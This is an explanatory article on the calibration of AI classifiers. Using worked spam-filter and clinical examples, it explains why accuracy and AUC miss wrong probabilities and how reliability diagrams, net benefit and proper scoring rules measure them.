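# Overconfidence and calibration in AI classifiers

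## What does a classifier's confidence mean, and when is it right?

A classifier is a model that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. A spam filter takes an email and labels it "spam" or "not spam", and a diagnostic classifier takes a scan and names a disease. Most classifiers also give a probability for the class they return, called the classifier's *confidence*, which is often used to decide what to do next. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) describes a self-driving car that should rely more on its other sensors when its obstacle-detecting network has low confidence, and a diagnostic system that should pass a case to a doctor when confidence in the diagnosis is low.

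These arrangements work only if the classifier's confidence is reliable. A classifier is *calibrated* when its probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes occur, so that of the cases to which it gives 80%, 80% turn out as predicted. It is *overconfident* if its average confidence is higher than its share of correct predictions, and *underconfident* if it is lower. Overconfidence is worse for the car and the clinic, because it can keep the car from giving its other sensors more weight and the clinic from sending a scan to the doctor.

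### From scores to probabilities

In a textbook case, Fisher's iris data, the input is a set of four measurements of a flower and the classes are three species: setosa, versicolor and virginica. A neural network for this task computes one raw score per species. These scores, the *logits*, can be any numbers, negative ones included. The *softmax* function turns them into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

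Here zₖ is the logit of class k, and the sum runs over all classes. Suppose the logits for one flower are 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add to 11.11. Dividing each by that total gives 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The predicted class is setosa, and the confidence is the largest of the three probabilities, 0.665.

Doubling the logits to 4, 2 and 0 keeps setosa first and virginica last but raises the confidence to 0.867. Both sets of outputs are positive and sum to one, as probabilities must. The formula doesn't determine which confidence, if either, matches how often flowers with these measurements are setosa.

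Checking whether a classifier's confidence is right requires data, and developers usually split theirs into three parts. The training algorithm adjusts the network's weights to fit the *training data*. Developers keep the *held-out data* (many papers write "validation set") out of training and use them to choose settings or to fit a correction to the probabilities. They use the *test data* only to measure the finished classifier. The separation matters because a large network can classify almost every training example correctly, so its accuracy on those examples is weak evidence of how it will do on new ones. Guo and colleagues assume that all three parts come from the same distribution, so their measurements apply only to inputs of the kind the classifier trained on.

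### What calibration requires

Write Y for the true class, Ŷ for the predicted class and P̂ for the confidence. Guo and colleagues define perfect calibration as

P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

The left side is the probability that a prediction is correct, given that its confidence is p. If the condition holds, we expect 80 of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 to be correct. No practical classifier meets the condition exactly. Nobody could verify it exactly, because confidence varies continuously and a finite test set rarely contains more than one prediction at any exact value. In practice, researchers group predictions with similar confidence.

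*Adaptive Cumulative Mass Calibration with Conformal Prediction* (2025) points out that calibration holds on average over all the inputs that receive the same confidence. Half the emails given a confidence of 0.8 might be easy ones, which the filter gets right 99% of the time, and half might be hard ones, which it gets right 61% of the time. The filter is calibrated on this group because it gets 80% right overall, but anyone who can tell the easy emails from the hard ones will see that 0.8 is too low for the easy ones and too high for the rest.

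The definition also covers only the top class. In *Evaluating model calibration in classification*, Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues (2019) imagine two classifiers given the same road scene. Both assign "no creature" a probability of 0.9, but the first assigns the remaining 0.1 to "person" and the second assigns it to "animal". Their confidence is identical, but a car might need to behave quite differently in the two cases.

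*Classifier Calibration*, a survey by Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), therefore separates three requirements. Confidence calibration is the top-class condition above. Classwise calibration requires the probabilities for each class, taken on their own, to match that class's frequency. Multiclass calibration requires that, among all inputs receiving the same full list of probabilities, the classes occur in those proportions. The three requirements are equivalent when there are two classes, but not when there are more.

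Vaicenavicius and colleagues construct a three-class classifier that passes both the confidence test and the classwise test, even though all six of the probability lists it outputs are wrong. When it outputs (0.6, 0.1, 0.3), the classes actually occur with frequencies (0.7, 0, 0.3). When it outputs (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), they occur with frequencies (0.5, 0.4, 0.1). These two outputs are equally common, so the errors for the first class cancel, and across the two it occurs 60% of the time, as predicted. Once the other four outputs are included, the remaining errors cancel too.

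Most published work nonetheless checks only the top class's probability, according to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025). One reason is that with many classes, there are rarely enough test cases to check the full list of probabilities. The same review warns that checking only the top class could matter for safety when the right action depends on an unlikely outcome with severe consequences. For example, if a classifier gives a 4% chance of a tumour, checking its confidence in "healthy" does not show whether the 4% is right.

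### Reading a reliability diagram

A *reliability diagram* plots observed frequency against stated probability. For a classifier, each point represents a band of test predictions with similar confidence. The horizontal axis shows the band's average confidence, and the vertical axis shows the share of its predictions that are correct. A perfectly calibrated classifier's points lie on the diagonal.

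The table gives invented figures for a spam filter tested on 1,000 emails. With two classes, the larger probability is always at least 0.5, so five bands cover every possible value.

| Confidence band | Emails | Average confidence | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 100 | 0.55 | 54 | 0.54 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 100 | 0.65 | 61 | 0.61 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 150 | 0.75 | 102 | 0.68 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 200 | 0.86 | 150 | 0.75 |
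| 0.9–1.0 | 450 | 0.97 | 396 | 0.88 |

The first point, at 0.55 confidence and 0.54 accuracy, lies almost on the diagonal. The last, at 0.97 confidence and 0.88 accuracy, lies well below it. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. Over all 1,000 emails, the average confidence is 0.84 and the accuracy is 0.76, so this filter is overconfident by about eight percentage points. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands, weighted by the number of emails in each. Here it is also 0.08, because confidence exceeds accuracy in every band.

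Silva Filho and colleagues recommend describing the last point as too far to the right rather than too low, because the observed frequency is a fact about the emails and only the stated probability can be adjusted. Fixing the filter means moving that point left, from 0.97 to 0.88.

The plotted points do not show how many predictions each one represents. The top band here holds 450 emails, but the plot would look much the same if it held nine and the filter got eight right. Band width is also a judgement call, because wide bands average out detail and narrow ones contain too few cases to estimate a frequency.

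Real reliability diagrams show confidence that is too high in some cases and too low in others. In 2017 Guo and colleagues compared two image networks on CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small pictures in 100 classes. LeNet, a five-layer design from the 1990s, stayed close to the diagonal. A much newer 110-layer ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was substantially higher than its accuracy. Silva Filho and colleagues reproduce 123 rain forecasts, published by Cleve Hallenbeck in 1920, that tended to be too low. Fifteen gave a chance of rain between 40 and 49%, and it rained on eight of those occasions, or 53%. Hallenbeck's higher forecasts were about ten points too low.

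### Why one confident error proves little

A calibrated classifier is wrong on 3 in every 100 predictions that it makes with a confidence of 0.97. Ten such predictions will include at least one error about a quarter of the time, if the errors are independent. So a single confident mistake is no evidence of bad calibration, unless the stated confidence was exactly 1, which one error refutes. In a passage that Silva Filho and colleagues quote, the UK Met Office used to explain that a dry day does not make an 80% forecast of rain wrong, and that such forecasts should be judged over "a long run of days".

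In the top band of the table, the filter classifies 450 emails with an average confidence of 0.97, so it should make 13 or 14 errors. It makes 54, far more than chance would explain.

### The forecaster who always states the base rate

Meteorologists worked on these questions long before anyone trained a neural network. At the US Weather Bureau, Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted to grade forecasts in a way that would not tempt forecasters to misstate their beliefs. His method, now called the Brier score, is an early proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by stating the true probability. Brier also sorted 85 rain forecasts into five probability bands, compared them with how often it rained, and concluded that the forecaster should adjust his scale. But he cautioned that good agreement between forecast probabilities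 and observed frequencies is not enough to show that forecasts are useful.

Calibration alone does not make forecasts good. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated. Dawid used this example to make the point in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), and DeGroot and Fienberg called the forecaster "clearly useless" in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters* (1983). The same problem can occur with a spam filter. If 20% of email is spam, a filter can label every message "not spam" with a confidence of 0.8. It will be right 80% of the time, so its confidence is calibrated, but it will catch no spam.

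This forecaster gives every day the same number and so lacks *discrimination*, which is how well the scores rank positive cases above negative ones, whatever their numerical values. The ROC curve, a plot of the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold, measures only discrimination. Brier scored ten actual forecasts, for a period in which it rained three times, on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst possible). They scored 0.19. Forecasting "30%" all ten times would have scored 0.42, and even that would have required knowing the rain frequency in advance.

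A classifier can also discriminate well without being calibrated. For example, a filter might give every spam message a 0.6 probability of being spam and every ordinary message 0.4. A threshold of 0.5 would separate the two kinds without error, but the filter would be underconfident, because all of the messages it scored 0.6 would be spam and none of those it scored 0.4 would be.

DeGroot and Fienberg proposed comparing calibrated forecasters by what they called refinement. Roughly, a forecaster is more refined if their probabilities spread further towards 0 and 1. The least refined always predicts the base rate, and the most refined says only 0% or 100% and is always right. Foster and Hart (2022) conclude that calibration should not be used to test expertise, since a forecaster can always make the calibration error arbitrarily small.

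Dawid's own theorem concerns a different weakness, in how forecasters judge themselves. A forecaster is coherent if his probabilities obey the laws of probability. A coherent forecaster who issues a probability every day and learns each outcome must be certain that he will prove well calibrated in the long run, however bad his record so far. Dawid rightly presented this as a problem for the theory of coherence. It also suggests why anyone checking for miscalibration has to compare the probabilities with the outcomes.

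### What "knowing what it does not know" can mean

People often ask whether a classifier knows what it does not know. This question contains three testable claims, although no test set measures self-knowledge in the literal sense.

1. The stated probabilities match the observed frequencies, which is calibration.
2. Confidence is lower on errors than on correct predictions, so that a user can tell which answers to check.
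3. Confidence is low on inputs unlike anything in the training data.

A classifier can pass one of these tests and fail another. The filter that labels everything "not spam" at 0.8 passes the first but fails the second, because its confidence is the same for errors and correct answers. The filter in the table is overconfident, so it fails the first test, but it passes the second. If we assign each email the average confidence of its band, the mean is about 0.86 for correct predictions and 0.77 for errors. That difference is modestly useful for deciding which predictions to check.

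A classifier can pass the first two tests and still fail the third, because ordinary test data contain no unfamiliar inputs. Silva Filho and colleagues leave such inputs out of their survey, partly because they consider only classifiers used in the setting where they were calibrated. If someone gives the iris classifier the measurements of a rose, the softmax divides all the probability among the three irises, because it has no "none of these" option. Every possible prediction is wrong, so a calibrated confidence on roses would be zero. But with three classes, the largest softmax probability is always at least one third, and the formula allows it to be 0.99.

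## Why do accuracy and ROC curves not show whether the probabilities can be trusted?

Researchers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy, the share of its predictions that are correct, or by the area under its ROC curve (AUC). Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2012) estimated in *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve...* that more than 6,000 scientific papers a year used the AUC. A classifier can do well on both measures even if its probabilities are badly wrong.

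To compute accuracy in a two-class problem, an evaluator picks a threshold, usually 0.5, and counts every score above it as a positive prediction, so a score of 0.51 counts the same as a score of 0.99. The ROC curve does not depend on a single threshold, but it uses only the order of the scores.

### Building an ROC curve

Suppose a spam filter scores six emails. The three spam messages get 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and the three ordinary ones get 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. We start with a threshold so high that the filter flags nothing, then lower it past one score at a time. At each step we record the true-positive rate (the share of spam flagged, also called sensitivity) and the false-positive rate (the share of ordinary mail flagged, or one minus the specificity).

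| Flag scores of at least | Spam flagged | Ordinary mail flagged | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 0.4 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The ROC curve joins these points, with the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis. It moves one step up for each spam message and one step right for each ordinary one. If all the spam ranked above all the ordinary mail, the curve would go straight up and then straight across, and the area under it would be 1. Scores unrelated to the class would give a curve near the diagonal and an area of about 0.5.

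The plot divides into nine equal squares, one for each pairing of a spam message with an ordinary one. A square lies under the curve exactly when the spam message in that pair has the higher score. This is true of every pair except the spam message at 0.4 and the ordinary email at 0.6, so the area under the curve (AUC) is 8/9, or about 0.89. In general, the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, counting ties as half.

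Squaring all six scores changes every probability but keeps the emails in the same order, so the ROC curve stays the same. Any strictly increasing function g also leaves the curve unchanged, because a score s is above a threshold t exactly when g(s) is above g(t). The threshold g(t) on the new scores therefore flags the same emails as t did on the old ones and gives the same point on the curve.

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all of ADNEX's probabilities by 100 would leave its AUC unchanged, but surgeons who relied on the reduced probabilities would withhold advanced surgery from women at extremely high risk. ADNEX's actual probabilities were also too low, though by less, when it was tested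 on 894 women whose data its developers had not used. Its AUC was 0.91, but there were 23% more malignant tumours than its probabilities implied.

### Equal accuracy, equal AUC, unequal costs

An invented example shows the harm such a fault can do. Of 1,000 patients, 500 belong to a high-risk group in which 400 have a disease, and 500 belong to a low-risk group in which 100 have it. Two models can tell the groups apart but cannot distinguish patients within a group. Model A gives each patient in the high-risk group a 0.8 probability of disease and each patient in the low-risk group 0.2. Model B gives them 0.99 and 0.01.

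At a threshold of 0.5, both models label the high group positive and the low group negative, and both are right about 800 patients. Their AUCs are equal too. Pairing each patient who has the disease with each one who does not gives 500 × 500 = 250,000 pairs. In both models, the diseased patient has the higher score in 160,000 pairs, the scores are tied in 80,000, and the healthy patient has the higher score in 10,000. Counting ties as half gives an AUC of 200,000 / 250,000, or 0.80.

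Model A is perfectly calibrated. Model B has an average confidence of 0.99 and an accuracy of 0.80, so it is overconfident by 19 percentage points. With two classes, multiplying A's logits by about 3.3 gives B's probabilities.

Now suppose that a clinic uses the probabilities to decide whom to send for a further test. It needs a threshold, and the threshold should depend on how bad each kind of error is. Let F be the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. If a patient has the disease with probability p, flagging that patient has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and not flagging has an expected cost of p × M. Flagging is cheaper when

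p × M > (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to p > F / (F + M).

If a miss does 19 times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold for flagging a patient is F/(F + M) = 1/(1 + 19) = 0.05, where F is the harm from a false alarm and M is the harm from a miss. This assumes that correct decisions do no harm. If they do, F is the extra harm from flagging a healthy patient instead of leaving that patient alone, and M is the extra harm from leaving a patient with the disease alone instead of flagging them.

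| Policy | Patients flagged | False alarms | Misses | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A at 0.05 | all 1,000 | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| Model B at 0.05 | 500 in the high group | 100 | 100 | 2,000 |
| Flag everyone, no model | all 1,000 | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| Flag nobody, no model | none | 0 | 500 | 9,500 |

Model B costs four times as much as model A, and the clinic would do better to ignore B and test everyone. All the extra cost comes from the low group, where B gives a probability of 0.01 but the true frequency is 0.2. Choosing by accuracy at the 0.05 threshold would lead the clinic to the wrong model, because accuracy is 80% for B and only 50% for A, which flags everyone.

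B's overconfidence does no harm at thresholds between 0.2 and 0.8, because the two models flag the same patients there. For a single decision, the probabilities only have to fall on the correct side of the threshold. But people who use the same model may need different thresholds. When clinicians from several countries discussed ADNEX, they arrived at thresholds ranging from 5% to 40%.

The clinic could also fix B's decisions without changing its probabilities, by testing thresholds on past cases and choosing the one with the lowest cost. Any threshold below 0.01 would make B flag everyone, just as A does. But this search requires cases with known outcomes, and the clinic would have to repeat it whenever the costs changed. With calibrated probabilities, the clinic can calculate the threshold from the costs alone.

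### How common the positive class is

An ROC curve also leaves out prevalence, the share of cases that are positive, because the true-positive rate depends only on the positive cases and the false-positive rate only on the negative ones.

Suppose a test has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%. If half of 1,000 people have the disease, the test correctly flags 450 of the 500 who are ill and wrongly flags 50 of the 500 who are healthy, so a positive result is right 90% of the time. If only 1% have the disease, the test flags 9 of the 10 who are ill and 99 of the 990 who are healthy. A positive result is then right in 9 cases out of 108, or about 8%, even though the test is at the same point on the ROC curve in both populations.

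A patient with a positive result wants to know the chance of being ill, which is 90% in the first population and 8% in the second. Sensitivity is the chance of a positive result among people who are ill, but nobody yet knows whether this patient is ill. A classifier that gives every positive result a probability of 0.9 would be calibrated in the first population and badly overconfident in the second, unless someone corrected its probabilities for the new prevalence.

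Accuracy depends on prevalence, but it is still uninformative here. The test is 90% accurate in both populations, while calling everyone healthy would be 99% accurate in the second. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine* warns that a model can reach high accuracy on a rare condition by predicting the majority class for every patient.

Some researchers call the AUC misleading for rare conditions and recommend the precision-recall curve, which plots the share of flagged cases that are positive against sensitivity. Van Calster and colleagues reject this advice in their 2024 guidance. They argue that the AUC measures discrimination, as it should, and that the precision-recall curve ignores true negatives, which usually matter in medicine. Neither the AUC nor the precision-recall curve measures calibration, because both depend only on the order of the scores.

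### Net benefit and decision curves

*Net benefit* measures decisions directly by weighing correct flags against false alarms:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

Here TP is the number of true positives, FP the number of false positives, n the number of cases and t the threshold. The factor t/(1 − t) weights false positives against true positives. At t = 0.05 it is 1/19, so 19 false positives cancel one true positive. The threshold can come from a person's preferences. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* (2008) gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. His choice implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy.

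A *decision curve* plots net benefit over a range of thresholds, alongside the net benefit of flagging everyone and of flagging nobody. Flagging nobody always has a net benefit of zero. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, suggest reading the vertical axis as "benefit" and the horizontal axis as "preference", because people who worry more about missing a disease choose a lower threshold. The table gives some points on the decision curves of models A and B.

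| Threshold | Model A | Model B | Flag everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.474 | 0.395 | 0.474 |
| 0.10 | 0.444 | 0.389 | 0.444 |
| 0.30 | 0.357 | 0.357 | 0.286 |
| 0.50 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.000 |
| 0.90 | 0.000 | −0.500 | −4.000 |

Model A always does at least as well as the better of the two simple policies, but Model B does worse at both ends of the threshold range, where its extreme probabilities lead to the wrong decision for a whole group. A threshold of 0.90 means that a false alarm is nine times as bad as a miss, yet B still flags the high group because it assigns them a risk of 0.99.

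ADNEX shows that a miscalibrated model can still be useful. At a threshold of 10%, it flagged 414 malignant and 164 benign tumours among the 894 women, for a net benefit of 0.443, compared with 0.428 if every woman had advanced surgery. The difference is equivalent to finding 14 more malignant tumours per 1,000 women with no more unnecessary operations. Van Calster and colleagues found that ADNEX had a higher net benefit than advanced surgery for everyone or for no one at all reasonable thresholds, even though its probabilities were too low.

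Correcting the probabilities can make a large difference to net benefit. *Explainable, modality-adaptive radiomics for MGMT methylation prediction in high-grade glioma* describes a model that uses scans to predict a chemical change to a gene in brain tumours. At a threshold of 0.575, its net benefit on the test data rose from 0.143 to 0.264 after Platt calibration, which refits the probabilities with an S-shaped function and normally preserves their order. An ROC curve depends only on that order, so it would not show a change of this kind. This is one model on one test set, so the size of the gain may not carry over to others.

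### The dispute over what the AUC averages

The AUC covers every threshold, which makes it seem attractive because evaluators often do not know how serious each kind of error will be when a classifier is used. Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, objected that it covers the thresholds incoherently.

Hand starts from the link between costs and thresholds. If we do not know the relative cost of the two errors, we can list the plausible cost ratios, give each a weight, find the lowest loss the classifier could achieve at each ratio, and average the results. Hand proved that the AUC is equivalent to such an average, with weights that come from the classifier's own scores. The average loss equals 2 × π₀ × π₁ × (1 − AUC), where π₀ and π₁ are the shares of the two classes.

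Model A gives half the patients a probability of 0.2 and the other half 0.8. A threshold of 0.2 suits someone who thinks a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, and 0.8 suits someone who thinks the reverse. In Hand's interpretation, A's AUC gives these two views equal weight. A calibrated model C gives 0.875 to 400 patients, of whom 350 have the disease, and 0.25 to the other 600, of whom 150 have it. Its AUC is also 0.80, but it gives 40% of the weight to the view that a false alarm is seven times as bad as a miss, and 60% to the view that a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm.

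Hand called this nonsensical, because the seriousness of a missed disease does not depend on which model missed it. He likened it to measuring one person's height in inches and another's in centimetres, then comparing the numbers. His alternative, the H measure, gives every classifier the same weights. By default, they peak where the two errors are equally serious and fall to zero at the extremes. Hand admitted that this default is arbitrary and preferred weights based on knowledge of the problem.

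Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011) replied in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance* that Hand's conclusion assumes that users always choose the best threshold for their costs. Many users do not know the best threshold, and one that was best on past data may not be best on new data. Flach and colleagues instead imagined a user who picks a case at random and uses its score as the threshold, whatever the costs. If all balances of cost and prevalence are equally likely, this user's expected loss is (1 − AUC)/2 + 1/4. That loss depends on the classifier's scores only through the AUC, so Hand's objection does not apply.

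They also showed that the H measure is a variation on an older measure, the area under the cost curve, and argued that Hand's changes were no better justified than the original. They pointed out that nobody disputes that the AUC is the probability of ranking a random pair correctly.

The reply shows that the AUC can be a coherent average, but the average assumes an odd user who often picks a bad threshold. As a result, even a classifier that ranks every case correctly has an expected loss of 1/4. Someone who knows the costs and has calibrated probabilities would do much better. Hand's analysis is closer to that person's situation, and the comparison of models A and C is still a fair reason not to rely on small differences in AUC.

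The H measure also gives models A and B the same value, because it assumes the best threshold for each cost ratio, so neither side's preferred measure would have exposed model B. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2012) later brought calibration into the discussion, finding that it affects which method of choosing thresholds is suitable. They recommended choosing a method that suits what the user knows about costs and prevalence, and then comparing expected losses.

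### The calibrated model behind the AUC

Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, argue that the AUC measures how well a model would perform if it were ideally calibrated. They prove that for a calibrated model the AUC equals an average of its accuracy at different prevalences, assuming that someone adjusts its probabilities to each prevalence and then uses a threshold of 0.5. For model A, the relevant prevalences are 20% and 80%. Its accuracy is 80% at both, which matches its AUC of 0.80. (The theorem as printed includes an additional factor of one half. This would give 0.40 here and appears to be a slip.)

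The theorem does not cover model B's actual probabilities, because they are not calibrated. B has the same AUC as A only because it ranks the patients in the same order, so its AUC describes what B could achieve if someone replaced its probabilities with A's. At a prevalence of 5%, for example, the adjustment lowers A's 0.8 to 0.17 and B's 0.99 to 0.84. A then labels everyone negative and is right 95% of the time, while B still labels the high group positive and is right only 80% of the time.

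Flores and colleagues, like Hand, object that the model's own scores determine the average. In their version, the scores determine which prevalences count, so an evaluator cannot choose the ones expected in a particular hospital. For their alternative, the DCA log score, the evaluator states how serious one type of error is relative to the other, and the lowest and highest plausible prevalence. The score then averages a version of net benefit over that range. It gives equal weight to equal steps in the log odds of prevalence, so 1 in 1,000 falls about midway between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000.

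The calculation is a modified log loss. If an adjusted probability falls outside the range relevant to the decisions, it is moved to the nearest end of that range, so errors that could not affect a decision are not penalized. The result is in units of true positives, so an evaluator can compare the loss from poor calibration directly with the loss from poor ranking.

Flores and colleagues tried this approach on predictions of death in hospital for intensive-care patients. The predictions separated survivors from non-survivors better among African American patients than among Caucasian patients, giving a noticeably higher AUC. But at equal prevalence, accuracy was consistently lower for African American patients, because the predictions for them were badly miscalibrated. The predictions for Caucasian patients had almost no calibration loss. The public data included too few African American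 patients to support a general conclusion, and the paper presents the case as an illustration. The method also assumes that patients with the same outcome have similar characteristics from one setting to another, and that someone can set sensible limits on the prevalence.

### Two heart-risk models

*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a real case in which the AUC favoured the worse-calibrated model. QRISK2-2011 and NICE Framingham both estimate a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. A study of two million UK patients found AUCs of 0.771 for QRISK2-2011 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham. QRISK2-2011 was well calibrated, but NICE Framingham overestimated risk.

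At the traditional threshold of 20% risk, QRISK2-2011 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for intervention, and NICE Framingham would select 206. The two models rank patients almost equally well, so a doctor comparing their AUCs would see little difference between them. But using NICE Framingham would mean treating nearly twice as many men, because a 20% risk from that model corresponded to a lower rate of disease.

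QRISK2 and Framingham are miscalibrated for some groups of patients but not for others. *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* reports that both were well calibrated overall among 1.1 million women, with 1.01 and 1.03 predicted cases for each observed one. In a smaller London cohort, *Ethnicity and prediction of cardiovascular disease* found an AUC of 0.72 for both models in men. Framingham overestimated the risk of African Caribbean men, though few of them had developed the disease. Among South Asian women, both models predicted only about half of the observed risk (52% for QRISK2 and 43% for Framingham).

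These models are older, and in 2023 the UK's guideline body, NICE, recommended QRISK3 in place of QRISK2 (*Age and sex specific thresholds for risk stratification of cardiovascular disease*). Newer models have similar problems. *Independent external validation and head-to-head comparison of guideline-recommended CVD risk prediction models* found that QRISK3, SCORE2 and PREVENT mostly overestimated men's risk. SCORE2's estimates were too high or too low depending on which events counted as cardiovascular disease. In *Development and validation of a new algorithm for improved cardiovascular risk prediction*, the developers of QR4, a proposed successor to QRISK3, report that QRISK3 overestimated risk among the patients it ranked highest in England. QR4 was well calibrated there, but its net benefit was only slightly larger than QRISK3's.

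### What to report, and when accuracy and AUC are enough

Van Calster and colleagues noted in 2019 that studies of clinical prediction models assessed calibration far less often than discrimination. Their 2024 guidance reviews 32 performance measures and treats four items as essential: the AUC, a reliability diagram, a measure of clinical usefulness such as net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of the predicted probabilities for patients with and without the condition. *AI-enabled cardiovascular devices*, a more specialised guide, also recommends interpreting discrimination and calibration together.

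Another criterion in the 2024 guidance is whether a measure is proper, meaning that no model can be expected to score better than one that gives the true probabilities. The AUC is proper only in a weak sense, because a model with wrong probabilities can tie, as B ties with A. Accuracy is improper at most thresholds that matter in medicine. At the 0.05 threshold above, for example, B's false probabilities gave 80% accuracy and A's true ones gave 50%. The Brier score and log loss are strictly proper, so only the true probabilities achieve the best expected value.

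Accuracy is a reasonable measure when the two kinds of error are about equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, and the test data have the same prevalence as the cases the classifier will be used on. Someone who only wants a label for each photograph in a collection may not need the probabilities.

The AUC is useful for comparing how well models rank cases, especially during development. A strictly increasing correction can later repair the probabilities, but it cannot raise a low AUC because it leaves the order of the cases unchanged. However, there is no AUC above which a model becomes useful, because usefulness also depends on the consequences of its errors.

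Ranking can also be all that matters when resources are limited. Hand and Anagnostopoulos, who otherwise object to the AUC, accept it as coherent when an organisation will investigate a fixed share of cases but does not yet know the share. Even then, the AUC treats all shares as equally likely, which they think is rarely, if ever, appropriate. If the share is known, it is simpler to count the positives among the selected cases. A clinic with room for 500 of the 1,000 patients would choose the same 500 with model A or model B and find the same 400 cases of disease, so B's overconfidence would do no harm.

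## How is calibration measured, and how far can the measurements be trusted?

A reliability diagram shows where a classifier's confidence goes wrong, but developers who compare many models usually want a single number. Most of them use the expected calibration error (ECE) from the first section. For N test predictions in M bins, Thompson and Desai (2026), in *Extending confidence calibration to generalised measures of variation*, write it as

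ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here |Bₘ| is the number of predictions in bin m, acc(Bₘ) is the share of them that are correct, and conf(Bₘ) is their average confidence. The *maximum calibration error* (MCE) takes the largest gap instead of the average:

MCE = maxₘ |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

The spam filter in the first section has an ECE of 0.08. The gaps in its five bands are 0.01, 0.04, 0.07, 0.11 and 0.09, so its MCE is the largest of these, 0.11. The MCE is useful when one badly wrong band could do serious harm, but it is unreliable when a band has only a few cases, because that band can have a large gap by chance.

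ECE detects the miscalibration that accuracy and AUC missed in the last section. Model A, whose probabilities matched the true frequencies in both groups of patients, has an ECE of 0, and model B has an ECE of 0.19. But a model that gives all 1,000 patients a probability of 0.5 also has an ECE of 0, like the forecaster who always states the base rate.

### Scores that reward honesty

Proper scoring rules grade calibration and discrimination together. The two most common ones have simple forms when there are two classes. If x is the stated probability of the positive class, and y is 1 for a positive case and 0 for a negative one, then

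Brier score = (x − y)²

log loss = −y ln x − (1 − y) ln(1 − x)

Evaluators average either score over the test cases, and lower is better. (Brier's original version also adds the squared error for the other class, which doubles the result.)

It takes a few lines to prove that honesty is the best policy under the Brier score. Suppose a case is positive with probability p and the forecaster states x. The score is (1 − x)² with probability p and x² with probability 1 − p, so its expected value is

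p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = x² − 2px + p = (x − p)² + p(1 − p).

The forecaster cannot change p(1 − p). The other term is zero when x = p and positive otherwise, so the forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the true probability.

Some reasonable-looking scores lack this property. Absolute error, |x − y|, for example, rewards overconfidence. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.8 expects an error of 0.32 if they report 0.8, but only 0.20 if they report 1.

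The table scores the two models and the constant one. The middle columns split the Brier score into parts, which the next subsection explains.

| Model | ECE | Brier score | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.8 and 0.2) | 0 | 0.160 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| B (0.99 and 0.01) | 0.19 | 0.196 | 0.036 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 for everyone | 0 | 0.250 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.69 |

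A ranks first on both scores. B does better than the constant model on the Brier score but worse on log loss, because the log loss is 4.6 for each patient for whom B gave the wrong outcome a 99% probability.

Brier score and log loss can also rank real forecasters differently. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, compared four services that forecast solar flares a day ahead. The Korean service, ASSA, had a better Brier score than MCSTAT, from Trinity College Dublin (0.184 against 0.193). But ASSA's log loss was infinite, which happens when a forecaster gives zero probability to even one outcome that then occurs. The economist Reinhard Selten thought this penalty unacceptable because it makes one wrong zero "an unforgivable sin". Whether he was right depends on how the forecast is used, and a very large penalty seems fair if someone will act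 irreversibly on a stated probability of zero.

Dimitriadis and colleagues offer a way to see what each score emphasizes. Every proper scoring rule is a weighted average, over all decision thresholds, of the loss from decisions made at each threshold. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while log loss gives much more weight to those near 0 and 1. A *Murphy curve* plots the loss at each threshold, and the area under it is the Brier score. At a threshold of 0.05, the curve's height is 0.05 for model A and 0.20 for model B, the same one-to-four ratio as the clinic's costs in the last section. The curves coincide between 0.2 and 0.8.

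### Splitting the Brier score

A poor Brier score can come from wrong probabilities, from weak ranking or from a hard problem. The average score splits accordingly:

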